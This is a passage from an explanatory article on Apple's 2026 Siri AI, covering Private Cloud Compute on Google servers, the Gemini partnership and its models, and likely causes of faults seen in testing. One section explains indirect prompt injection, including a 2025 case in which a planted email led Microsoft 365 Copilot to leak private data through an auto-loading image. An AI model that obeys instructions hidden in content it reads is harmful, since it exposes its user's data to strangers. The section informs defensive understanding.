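Few users could do such work themselves, as Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, pointed out in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. He still welcomed Apple's openness because it lets researchers and regulators test the company's claims for everyone else.

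### The extension to Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. Two of the three new server models still run on those servers. The largest runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud data centres because, according to Macworld, it needs more computing power than Apple's servers provide. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the companies had not disclosed how much capacity Apple would use or which regions were involved.

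Someone else now owned the building and the machines, which the original design had avoided. Part of the solution is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts and isolates a running program's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. The servers' NVIDIA chips and Intel processors both support it. Google's Titan security chip helps establish that the machine is genuine.

Apple's engineers did not want to rely on this alone. People with special access to a server can sometimes learn secrets indirectly, for example by measuring how long an operation takes. Apple therefore assumes that any software on the machine could expose the user's data, from the components' built-in code upwards, and applies the same ban on special access and outside inspection to all of it. Google Cloud says its contributions include an open-source version of the software that runs underneath Apple's,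 which the two companies developed together.

Somebody could also tamper with a hardware component before it reaches the data centre. Apple keeps a record of every Google machine in the system and can add entries but not secretly remove them. If a corrupted component could leak user data, the proof that the machine is running the right software must rest on chips from at least two independent makers, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one.

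Google cannot install software on these machines, according to Sebastien Marineau-Mes, an Apple vice president for software. "We, and only we, can deploy software to these nodes," he told reporters, the Hindustan Times reported. He added that an iPhone would not communicate with anything Apple had not signed. If the design works as described, Google supplies the building, the power and the machines but cannot read the data that passes through them.

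Scientific American was more cautious, arguing in June that until Apple opened the Google arrangement to outside inspection, the security of the data sent there would rest "largely on the company's word". Apple did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment. But its security engineers had promised to publish the software, offer research tools and give researchers access to working machines, as with Apple's own servers. Later in June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, explained the extension at a conference on confidential computing, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

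Apple's promise of inspection gives less assurance than an inspection would, and the wording of its own post supports the critics. The engineers wrote that the Google part of the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. Developers could try Siri AI from 8 June, so some of their requests may have gone to Google's data centres before all the safeguards were in place. In July, InfoQ still listed the updated security guide as planned for later in 2026. When Apple released Siri AI in September, its privacy notice contained a single promise covering all of Private Cloud Compute and did not mention Google's data centres.

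### Instructions hidden in a message

Private Cloud Compute protects a request from Apple, Google and anyone who breaks into a server, but it doesn't protect Siri from malicious instructions in the messages it reads. Siri has to read messages to find Anna's podcast, and strangers can send the user messages. A language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a message in the same stream, so it may mistake a sentence in the message for a command. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

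Scientific American explains that an assistant is at risk if it can read private data, take in text from people the user does not trust and send information out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Siri AI is designed to do all three. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the chain of permissions linking a model to many apps makes the problem harder.

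In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant comparable to the new Siri. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed the hidden instructions and sent out private data through an image that loaded automatically. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

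Siri asks the user before it sends a message. This offers some protection, because the user can refuse an unexpected text to a stranger. Asking first would not have stopped the attack on Copilot, which involved no message and no request for approval. No independent researchers had tested Siri AI in ordinary use when Scientific American published its article.

This danger may have been one reason Apple postponed the features in March 2025. Willison (2025) wrote at the time that he had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security", because the new Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers. Federighi and Rockwell both cited quality when they explained the change of architecture, and neither gave security as a reason.

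## In what sense is the new Siri powered by Google's Gemini?

Google contributed mainly to the new Siri's language models, and Apple built the parts around them. It is harder to establish how much of the models comes from Google. Apple has explained Google's part in four of the five models fairly clearly, but has said much less about the largest.

### The agreement of January 2026

Apple and Google described a "multi-year collaboration" in their joint statement of 12 January 2026, which Google published. They said the next generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help run future features, including the more personalised Siri.

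Google would supply model technology and computing, and Apple would build its next models on them. Apple also promised to keep running Apple Intelligence on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. It said a careful evaluation had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models.

*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that by July 2025 Apple was evaluating models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google's. The digest also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple because it was developing its own devices.

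The companies disclosed no price or technical details, and they did not explain what "based on" meant. Apple might run a modified copy of a Gemini model on its servers, or it might train models of its own design on Gemini's outputs. Both would fit the wording, but Google's model would answer Siri users' questions only in the first case.

### The reported price and size

The best-known figures for the deal predate the announcement and do not appear in the joint statement. On 5 November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The article cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and the companies were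 still finalising the agreement.

A billion dollars is small next to the $20 billion or so that Google pays Apple every year to be the iPhone's default search engine, according to the DeepLearning.AI digest. The digest also cites a Financial Times description of the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, and a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Apple would fine-tune Google's models (train them further for its own purposes).

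According to the digest, Bloomberg's reports described two models. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model, known inside Apple as Apple Foundation Models version 10, was a Gemini model modified to run on Apple's own servers, and Apple meant it for iOS 26.4. A more capable version 11 would follow with the chatbot in iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers.

Later coverage often missed this distinction. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that the rebuilt Siri ran on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google's data centres. Bloomberg had given that size for the earlier model, the one for Apple's servers. The Next Web may have had new information, but it seems more likely that it repeated the November figure. Apple has not published the size of any of its server models.

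If Bloomberg had the version numbers right, employees testing the new Siri in February were probably using a different server model from the one that handles Siri AI's hardest requests today. Their results, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence about the released models.

### The five models of June 2026

Apple presented AFM 3, the third generation of its models, on 8 June. In its press release, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple’s WWDC Announcement of the New Apple Intelligence System* (2026), Apple called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". An overview on Apple's machine learning site describes the five models in more detail.

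| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices with at least 8 GB of memory | General requests on the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | Apple devices with at least 12 GB of memory | Siri's expressive voices, dictation and other work on the device |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Undisclosed | Apple's servers | Most requests that need a server |
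| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Undisclosed | Apple's servers | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Undisclosed | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

The memory requirements come from iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*. Core is a successor to the 3-billion-parameter model Apple already had on its phones. It is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every piece of text it reads or writes. Core Advanced is nearly seven times as large, but its unusual design lets it run on a phone that could not comfortably hold all of it in memory.

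### How a large model fits on a phone

A phone keeps data in working memory, or DRAM, and in flash storage. Working memory is fast but small, and the operating system shares it with every open app. Flash storage, which holds photos and apps, is much larger but much slower. A language model normally has to fit entirely in working memory while it runs.

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. If Apple stores each parameter in 4 bits, 20 billion parameters take 10 GB, which would leave 2 GB for iOS and everything else on a phone with 12 GB of memory. One billion parameters would take 0.5 GB, and four billion would take 2 GB. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of compression.

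| Bits per parameter | All 20 billion | 4 billion active | 1 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 4 | 10 GB | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 2 | 5 GB | 1 GB | 0.25 GB |

These figures leave out the extra memory that a model needs to keep track of the conversation it is working on.

Core Advanced keeps all its parameters in flash storage and copies some of them into working memory. Most of the parameters belong to blocks called experts, a term from a common design called mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model selects a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may require any of the other experts.

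Apple's model selects experts much less often. When a request arrives, a small dense part of the network processes it and selects suitable experts. The phone copies these from flash storage and combines them with a large set of shared experts that are always active. Together they form a dense model of modest size, which begins generating the answer. The model repeats the selection from time to time as it generates. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each kind of task, with only 1 billion for speech.

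Choosing the active parameters for each token would be far too slow. If a phone read 2 GB a second from flash and had to replace all 4 billion active parameters, at 4 bits each, before every token, it would produce one token a second, and a 100-token reply would take 100 seconds. Loading the same 2 GB once, at the start, would take one second. Willison singled out this time difference when he wrote about the models the day after the announcement.

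In October, Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, tested the design by recording what a MacBook Pro read from its disk and how much memory and power it used (*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, 2026). Simon opened no model files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. The file of experts was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter for a model with 20 billion parameters, so the assumption of 4 bits is too high, at least on a Mac. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the technical report on Apple's previous generation, described the same degree of compression for that year's smaller on-device model.

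Simon found that the model picked new experts about every 32 tokens. Shortly after a long request, it took up a little over 2 GB of memory, about a third of it for separate safety models. An open model of the same class took up about 16 GB on the same computer. At 2 bits per parameter, all of Core Advanced would just about fit in the memory of a 12 GB phone, but it would take up 5 GB that other apps could use.

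Apple's researchers invented this design. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that they first submitted their paper on the underlying technique, Instruction-Following Pruning, in January 2025, a year before the agreement with Google. The main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, also builds on an Apple design, a 2025 one in which several smaller networks, called tracks, work side by side and rarely need to exchange results. Apple therefore probably did not take the architecture of these two models from Google.

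### How Apple trained the models

A language model is first pre-trained, which means it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Apple pre-trained its models on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud business. Many companies rent TPUs, and doing so does not make a model a Gemini model. Apple says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised.

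Next, Apple trained the models on examples of good answers. It then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to score higher. Finally, Apple compressed each model for the chips it would run on. It did this during training so that the models could learn to compensate for the lost precision.

Apple says it trained the models on public information, licensed and purchased material, open-source data, data from its own studies, and synthetic data. It says it did not use customers' private data or their interactions with its products. In the overview, Apple credits Google with collaborating on the models but does not explain what Gemini contributed to their training. Apple's executives gave reporters more detail the same day.

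### What Apple's evaluations measured

Apple tested the models mainly by asking people which answers they preferred. Its in-house graders judged how well each answer followed the instructions, whether it was truthful and how it was presented. In side-by-side tests, they compared a new model's answer with its 2025 predecessor's answer to the same prompt.

On text, the graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 per cent of prompts and the 2025 server model on 8.7 per cent. The remaining 26.6 per cent were presumably ties. The small Core model won on 45.6 per cent of prompts and lost on 23.3 per cent. Excluding ties, Cloud won about 88 per cent of comparisons and Core about 66 per cent, so the server model improved much more than the small one.

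Apple reported the image results in two different ways, so the published percentages can't be compared directly. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 37.8 per cent of image prompts, against 9.6 per cent for its predecessor. For Core, the phone's model, Apple reported a preference of more than 61 per cent, but counted only the cases in which graders preferred one answer to the other. On that basis Cloud's figure would be about 80 per cent, so Cloud made the bigger advance.

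Apple also had graders score answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud was roughly 36 per cent higher than with the 2025 model, in relative terms. If the old model had scored 50 out of 100, the new one would have scored 68, but Apple did not publish the scores. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by about 10 per cent on text and by 14 per cent on both images and mathematics.

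In separate speech tests, listeners rated Core Advanced's general voice 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for the voice Apple was already using. In dictation, graders preferred Core Advanced's transcription in 44.7 per cent of cases and the old system's in 17.6 per cent.

These results are good evidence that Apple's models improved within a year, especially on the server. But Apple compared them only with its own older models, so the results don't show that the new ones match those of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and a large margin is easier to achieve over a weak predecessor. Apple did not report how many prompts or graders it used, and it noted that the models were still in development. The tests also covered only answers to single prompts, not the tasks that had delayed the new Siri, such as finding a message and then acting on it in another app.

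Simon's small test is one of the few outside comparisons. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced came last of four models that can run on the same Mac, though it used about a third of the energy of the best open model. The result is consistent with Apple's developer guide, which advises against using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning.

Apple promised fuller evaluations, including benchmarks, in a technical report "later this summer". The previous year's report (Apple, 2025) came out on 17 July, within six weeks of the developer conference, and compared Apple's models with other companies' models. No equivalent for AFM 3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In late October, Simon was still piecing together a description of Core Advanced because Apple had not published a model card, the page where a developer normally describes a model.

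### What Federighi ruled out

Apple's Federighi told reporters on 8 June that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He said that Siri AI contained none of the Gemini app's code, and that Apple used neither the models "that Google deploys to their customers" nor Google's means of delivering them.

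Part of the confusion comes from Google's naming. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, points out that Google uses "Gemini" both for its models and for the assistant on Android phones that competes with Siri. Federighi's answer rules out the idea that Siri is now that assistant under a different name.

Federighi's remark about the models would still be true if Google had made a version of Gemini for Apple alone, because Google would not be deploying that version to its own customers. Bloomberg had reported such a custom model. Welch (2026), in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, interpreted the remark this way and wrote that Apple relies on Google's AI models, but not the same ones Google uses itself.

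### Where the claim about Gemini's outputs comes from

Many accounts describe the AFM 3 models as distilled from Gemini. In distillation, a developer gives many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student can also learn the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. The student can be much smaller than the teacher. It runs without the teacher and need not share any of the teacher's weights.

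The claim comes from Subramanya, who spoke at the same event as Federighi. He described Core, Core Advanced, Cloud and the image model, and said that Apple had trained "all of these" on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Frontier models are a company's most capable ones. This is Apple's own account, but the company has not said how many outputs it used or at what stage.

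MacRumors concluded from Subramanya's remarks that Google's contribution was "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", though the remarks it quoted do not contain the word "distillation". The interpretation is reasonable, since distillation usually means training one model on another's outputs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI digest, then quoted MacRumors' phrase as Subramanya's and applied it to all five models. Subramanya was speaking of only four of them, not Cloud Pro.

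One piece of outside evidence also points to Google. Before a language model can process text, a component called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Simon found that Core Advanced uses the same list of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. A shared list makes it easier for a student to copy a teacher's probabilities, because both divide a sentence at the same points. The match would also be expected if Apple had started from a model that Google had already trained. But anyone can adopt Gemma's list, so the match shows that Apple drew on Google's work but not how much.

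### The open question of Cloud Pro

Cloud Pro is the model that might literally be "Gemini-powered". Subramanya said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", and Apple's executives apparently did not give the same account of its training as they gave for the other four models. Cloud Pro is also the only model that runs in Google's data centres, and it does the work that Bloomberg's sources had expected a customised Gemini model to do.

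At first reading, Apple's overview suggests the opposite. If all five models began from a common foundation that Apple pre-trained, Cloud Pro is an Apple model that happens to be about as good as Google's best. But Apple did not say where the common foundation came from. In January it had called Google's technology the foundation for its models, and if it meant the same thing in June, all five could descend from a Gemini model. The smaller models' different architectures make this less likely but don't rule it out, since developers can convert or prune a trained network into a different architecture.

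Apple published no direct comparison with Gemini, and the published scores don't show whether Cloud Pro performs like Google's best models. Cloud Pro beat AFM 3 Cloud by only about 10 per cent on text. If Cloud Pro does perform like Google's best models, either AFM 3 Cloud isn't far behind them or the prompts were too easy to separate Cloud Pro from AFM 3 Cloud.

AppleInsider made the strongest case against describing Siri as powered by Gemini. It argued that Apple had announced from the start that Siri would run on Apple Foundation Models, and that commentators who expected a renamed Gemini had ignored this. That point is sound, since the January statement names Apple's models, not Google's, as the ones behind Siri. AppleInsider also wrote that the models were "all-Apple through-and-through" and that their users would never touch "a drop of Google code", which goes further than Apple did.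 Some of the software on Cloud Pro's servers is partly Google's work, and a model isn't wholly Apple's if Apple refined it on the answers of Google's best models.

The Next Web made the opposite error when it described all of Siri as running on a Gemini model in Google's cloud. Four of the five models run on Apple's chips, two of them on the user's device. Setting a timer, for example, uses no Google model or server.

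For those four models, "trained with help from Gemini" is more accurate than "powered by Gemini", because Gemini is not running when they answer. "Gemini-powered" may be right for Cloud Pro, but nobody outside Apple and Google can tell from the public evidence. How often the distinction matters to a user depends on how many requests reach Cloud Pro, which Apple has not published.

Apple and Google have also not disclosed the financial terms, the length of the contract, or which Gemini models Apple used. It is unclear whether Apple received the weights of those models or only their outputs. This would matter most if the partnership ended. The models on customers' phones could technically keep working, because they run without connecting to Google. But Apple would have to host Cloud Pro elsewhere, and it would need another teacher model to train the next generation unless its own models had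 become good enough.

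## What was going wrong in testing?

Gurman described six faults in the new Siri that Apple's staff were testing in early 2026. Siri did not always process requests properly and could take too long to respond. It cut people off when they spoke quickly, and it had trouble with complex requests that needed more processing time. The in-app actions worked only some of the time. Siri also sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself.

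Gurman did not trace any of these symptoms to a component, so any explanation of them must be inferred from the design Apple later described and from how similar assistants fail.

The severity of the faults is also unknown, since neither Gurman nor Apple gave an error rate or a response time. Gurman wrote that the in-app actions "don't function reliably in all cases", which could describe a feature that failed once in a hundred attempts or every other time. Software normally has faults before release, and a tester who talks to a reporter is more likely to mention the failures than the successes. The list is still worth taking seriously because testers found these faults only weeks before Apple's internal target.

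### Cutting people off

An assistant uses a component called an endpointer to detect when the user has finished speaking. If the endpointer waits too long, the assistant feels slow, and if it stops listening too soon, the assistant acts on an unfinished sentence.

Apple's *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), a study of speech recognition for people who stutter, explains how one of the company's endpointers worked. For each short slice of sound, a model estimated how likely it was that the request was complete, based on how long the user had been silent and how likely the latest word was to be the last. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped listening.

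The standard threshold cut off 3 per cent of requests from the general population. The researchers then tested it and three higher thresholds on 5,370 recordings from people with a moderate or severe stutter.

| Threshold tuned for | Requests cut off | Median wait after the user finished |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
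| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Other designs face the same trade-off. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, found that an assistant that replies after a fixed length of silence must wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than a tenth of the speaker's pauses. By contrast, in Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues' *TurnBench* (2026), human listeners who took over smoothly began speaking a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished. None of the 14 systems it compared could match this without too many false alarms.

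Gurman's version of the fault is odd, because assistants usually interrupt people who pause, and fast talkers should leave shorter pauses than slow ones. A timer that is too short would therefore poorly explain a bug that mainly affects fast speakers.

A better candidate is the part of the endpointer that uses the transcribed words. If speech recognition falls behind a fast speaker, the endpointer may be working from outdated text. It could treat "Text Anna" as a complete request when the speaker has already gone on to "that I'm running late".

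The endpointer might also have learned a misleading pattern from speaking rate. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) points out that a person's average speaking rate hardly changes within a turn, so it can't mark the end of one. It still helps a detector predict endings, because different speakers tend to end their turns in different ways. A detector that relied on this could misjudge anyone who spoke unusually fast. Developers can't rely on silence alone either. In the same study, a detector that used only the presence of speech and the length of silences scored 0.63, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

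Apple may also have trained the endpointer on the wrong kind of speech. People mostly gave the old Siri short commands, but the new one encourages longer requests. In *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector once on single requests to machines and once on telephone conversations between people. On customer service calls, the detector trained on single requests fired too early in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 19.1 per cent for the one trained on conversations. The detector trained on conversations also did better on short voice commands, so its advantage was not just due to being tested on speech similar to its training data. Training on the wrong kind of speech would explain why an assistant interrupts everybody too often, but it is a weaker explanation for why fast speakers in particular had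 trouble.

Siri was not the only voice assistant that interrupted people. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played recordings of real people, including their hesitations, to six voice agents, which are assistants that hold a spoken conversation and can operate other software. The agents' interruption rates ranged from 13.5 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, to 47.9 per cent.

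### Slow replies

Siri's response time includes the time it takes to detect that the user has finished speaking, recognise the words, find any personal data it needs, run a language model and carry out the action. If the request goes to a server, it also includes the trip there and back. Any of these steps could have made the test versions slow.

Lin and colleagues measured how much of the wait comes from the agent itself. They used simulated tools that responded instantly, so the delays did not include time waiting for a shop's website or an airline's database. The agents still took between 4.25 and 10.12 seconds on average to give the answer. The slowest was a chain of three separate models, one to recognise speech, one to reason and one to speak, which took 8.78 seconds to say its first word. Siri AI also has separate models for these jobs, although some of them run on the phone and avoid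 the network delay. If the February version had a similar design, modest delays in each part could have added up to a long one.

A developer can hide slowness by making the assistant talk while it works. One of the six agents, Ultravox, opened 88 per cent of its responses with filler such as "Let me check on that". It also interrupted users the most, because it often started the filler before they had finished. Apple could easily have made Siri feel faster by shortening the time its endpointer waits after each request, but this would have caused more cut-offs. Such a change may connect the slowness of late 2025 with the cut-offs of early 2026, though nothing Gurman reported shows that Apple made it.

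Complaints about speed may go back to October 2025, when AppleInsider relayed a report by Gurman that people testing iOS 26.4 had "concerns" about Siri's performance. He gave no details then, and "performance" can mean speed or quality, but the timing fits the sluggishness in late 2025 that he described in February.

The language model is a likely cause of that slowness, since larger models need more computation for every word. It is unclear which model staff were testing, because Apple and Google were still finalising their agreement that November. It may have been Apple's own models, an early version of the Google-based one, or both at different times. Apple kept its March target until January, which suggests the speed improved enough for executives to think the date was still possible.

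Faster hardware only partly reduces the extra delay on complex requests. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents. They took 1.2 to 3.9 seconds to start a tool when the user asked for one thing, and 4.7 to 37.4 seconds when the user asked for five things at once. The slowest agent started each tool only after the previous one had finished, while the other four started them together.

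Some requests take longer because Siri has to complete one step before starting the next. If a user asks it to find an image, edit it and send it to a contact, Siri can't start editing until it has found the image. Gurman's wording also doesn't make clear what the testers saw. Siri may have answered complex requests correctly but slowly, or some component may have timed out before the model had finished.

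### Misprocessed requests

"Siri doesn't always properly process queries" is the vaguest complaint and could describe a failure in almost any part of the system. If the user asks for the podcast Anna sent, speech recognition might transcribe "Anna" as "Hannah". The search of personal data might return nothing, or the podcast Anna sent last year. The language model might receive the right message but pass the wrong episode to the app. The user would see a wrong answer in each case, but Apple would have to fix a different part.

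In Lin and colleagues' tests of other assistants, all six agents were better at choosing the right tool than at filling in its details. GPT-Realtime scored 0.88 out of 1 for choosing tools and 0.68 for details such as dates and destinations, though the two scores are calculated differently, so the exact gap means little. For Siri, the equivalent would be recognising that the user wants to send a photo but sending it to the wrong person.

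People also change their minds mid-sentence. They may ask for a flight to New York, then say "actually, wait" and change it to Boston. GPT-Realtime completed 59 per cent of tasks with such a correction, while the conventional three-model chain completed 18 per cent. Apple's testers presumably spoke like this too, but Bloomberg's sources did not say which sorts of request went wrong.

Personal context adds another difficulty because Siri must first find the right information, which may be why this feature was the most likely to be delayed. If the search returns the wrong message, the language model cannot easily detect that a better one exists, so it can give a fluent but wrong answer. The user may not notice the error until someone has acted on it, for example by going to the wrong airport.

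### Why chained requests fail

An assistant can be unreliable even when each of its parts works well. To carry out the command to find, edit and send a picture, Siri has to understand the sentence, find the right picture, apply the right edit, identify the right contact and send the result. If each of these five steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time, all five would succeed about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one request in four would fail. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the whole request would succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

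The percentages here and in the table are invented. Nobody has published success rates for the new Siri's individual steps. The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer requests.

| Success rate of each step | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

At the March 2025 staff meeting, according to Bloomberg, Robby Walker, the manager in charge of Siri, said the first version worked between two-thirds and 80 per cent of the time. If every request had needed five equally reliable steps, then by the same arithmetic each step would have worked between 92 and 96 per cent of the time. Steps that reliable would explain why Walker could still show his staff successful examples, in which Siri found his driving licence number, picked out photos of a particular child and added content and recipients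 to an email.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *t* steps succeed is *p* to the power *t*. That chance falls below half at the 14th step if *p* is 95 per cent, and at the 69th if it is 99 per cent, so a small improvement in each step allows much longer requests. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a failure in one does not affect the next, and that the assistant never corrects a mistake.

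Real systems break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell as they went on. By the 15th turn, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy fell partly because the models made more mistakes when their input included their earlier mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

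An assistant can also do better than the formula if it notices that a step has failed and tries again, but this seems to be uncommon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption, "not an empirically confirmed law". It found that long tasks tend either to go fine or to go badly off course.

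Siri's chains of actions are short, so an early mistake matters more than a gradual loss of accuracy over dozens of turns. If Siri finds the wrong photo, for example, it may edit and send that photo without making another mistake.

The tests on voice agents are closer to Siri's situation, and the agents did somewhat worse than multiplying their single-tool success rates would predict. In the test by He and colleagues, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live each chose the right tool and details at the first attempt in 97 per cent of cases with one tool. At that rate, an agent would get five independent tools right in about 84 per cent of cases. In the longer cases, the two agents scored 76 and 81 per cent, and GPT Realtime 1.5 fell from a perfect score to 64 per cent. A quarter of these cases involved a sixth tool, which explains a little of the shortfall, and with 80 such cases per agent the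 smaller gaps could be due to chance. The requests were also separate errands that the user had listed together, so a mistake in one could not spoil the next, as it can when Siri edits a picture and then sends it.

Lin and colleagues did test steps that depended on one another. GPT-Realtime completed 75 per cent of the easy tasks, which needed one step, and 43 per cent of the hard ones, which needed several steps and had conflicting requirements. Grok completed 58 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Both were among the best voice agents available in April 2026, when Apple was trying to finish the new Siri. Unreliable in-app actions were therefore a problem for the whole industry, and Apple's may have been no worse than its rivals'.

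Apple's testers complained about both mistakes and slow responses. Letting the model reason for longer and check its work is the obvious way to reduce mistakes, but it also makes the assistant slower. For complex requests, Apple could not easily fix one problem without making the other worse.

### Requests sent to ChatGPT

Siri's existing link to ChatGPT was useful when Siri had no answer, but the test versions sometimes used it when Apple's own technology should have been enough. This works badly for personal requests, because ChatGPT has no access to the phone's index of messages and so can't find Anna's podcast.

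The likely cause is the router, the component that directs each request. Routing is hard because it has to happen before the difficulty of the request is known. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) calls this "a bet on latent complexity" and notes that a request's length is a weak guide to its difficulty. "What did Mum say about Sunday?" is short, but answering it requires a search of private messages and some understanding of the family.

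Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that handing a request to a larger model helps only if the small model would have got the answer wrong and the larger one gets it right. If both would succeed, the handover wastes money, and if only the small model would succeed, it does harm. Handing over a request for Anna's podcast would be harmful in this way, provided Siri's own search works.

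One way to decide whether the small model should pass on a question is to ask it the same question several times and pass it on if the answers disagree. In one paper's tests on school mathematics problems, this was good at spotting the small model's mistakes. But the small model has to produce all those answers first, ten of them in one of the paper's cost calculations. On a phone, that would add to the delays testers were already complaining about. A router that uses less computation makes more mistakes, and one that often rates the small model's answers as unreliable will send too many questions to ChatGPT.

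Another possible explanation is that the router works properly, and Siri turned to ChatGPT only after finding nothing in the index or running out of time. The handover would then be a result of the other faults, and fixing the search would fix it too. Gurman wrote that Siri "falls back" on ChatGPT, which fits this explanation slightly better, but two words in a news report are weak evidence. Apple could tell from its logs which explanation is right.

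### Did Apple's privacy rules slow the work?

Gurman suggested that Apple's strict stance on privacy might be one reason the personal-data features were taking so long. This is plausible, because a company that stores its users' requests can look up the ones that failed, find out why and train its models on them. Apple relies instead on licensed and synthetic data, and synthetic messages may lack the nicknames, private jokes and changing plans found in real ones.

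Apple can ask volunteers for real data, as it did for the 2023 stuttering study. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* used recordings from 91 people who stutter, each of whom spoke at least 121 commands into a phone. Apple collected the recordings in two rounds, in 2020 and 2021. Those from the first 50 people were enough to reduce cut-offs among the rest from 23.8 per cent to under 5. That is a good result from so little data, but the volunteers only had to make up commands. To test personal context in the same way, they would have to hand over years of messages, including ones other people had sent them.

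This explanation has a weakness, because the new Siri had no customers in February 2026 and no company in Apple's position would have had a record of the new Siri's failed requests. The testers were Apple's own staff, who could try it on their own messages and report what went wrong. Rivals would still have had an advantage from their existing assistants, but the strict rules should hurt Apple more after a release than before one. The rules also do little to explain the requests sent to ChatGPT or the slowness in late 2025.

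Siegler offered a different explanation the day after the report. Apple had announced its partnership with Google only a month earlier, and he thought that swapping one model for another would break "a million little edge cases". This is plausible because instructions that work well with one model often need rewriting for the next, and each tool needs testing again. It would also explain why new faults appeared so late. However, Apple's engineers may have had Google's technology for some time before the announcement, which would weaken his explanation.

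The larger cause is probably the rebuild that Rockwell described in the remarks 9to5Mac published. If Apple began it in spring 2025, it had about a year to replace the foundations of a product that runs on hundreds of millions of phones, and it also changed the models during that year. A rushed rebuild would produce faults throughout the system, which is what Gurman's sources described. Neither Rockwell nor Federighi blamed the privacy rules, though they would have had little reason to criticise something Apple advertises.

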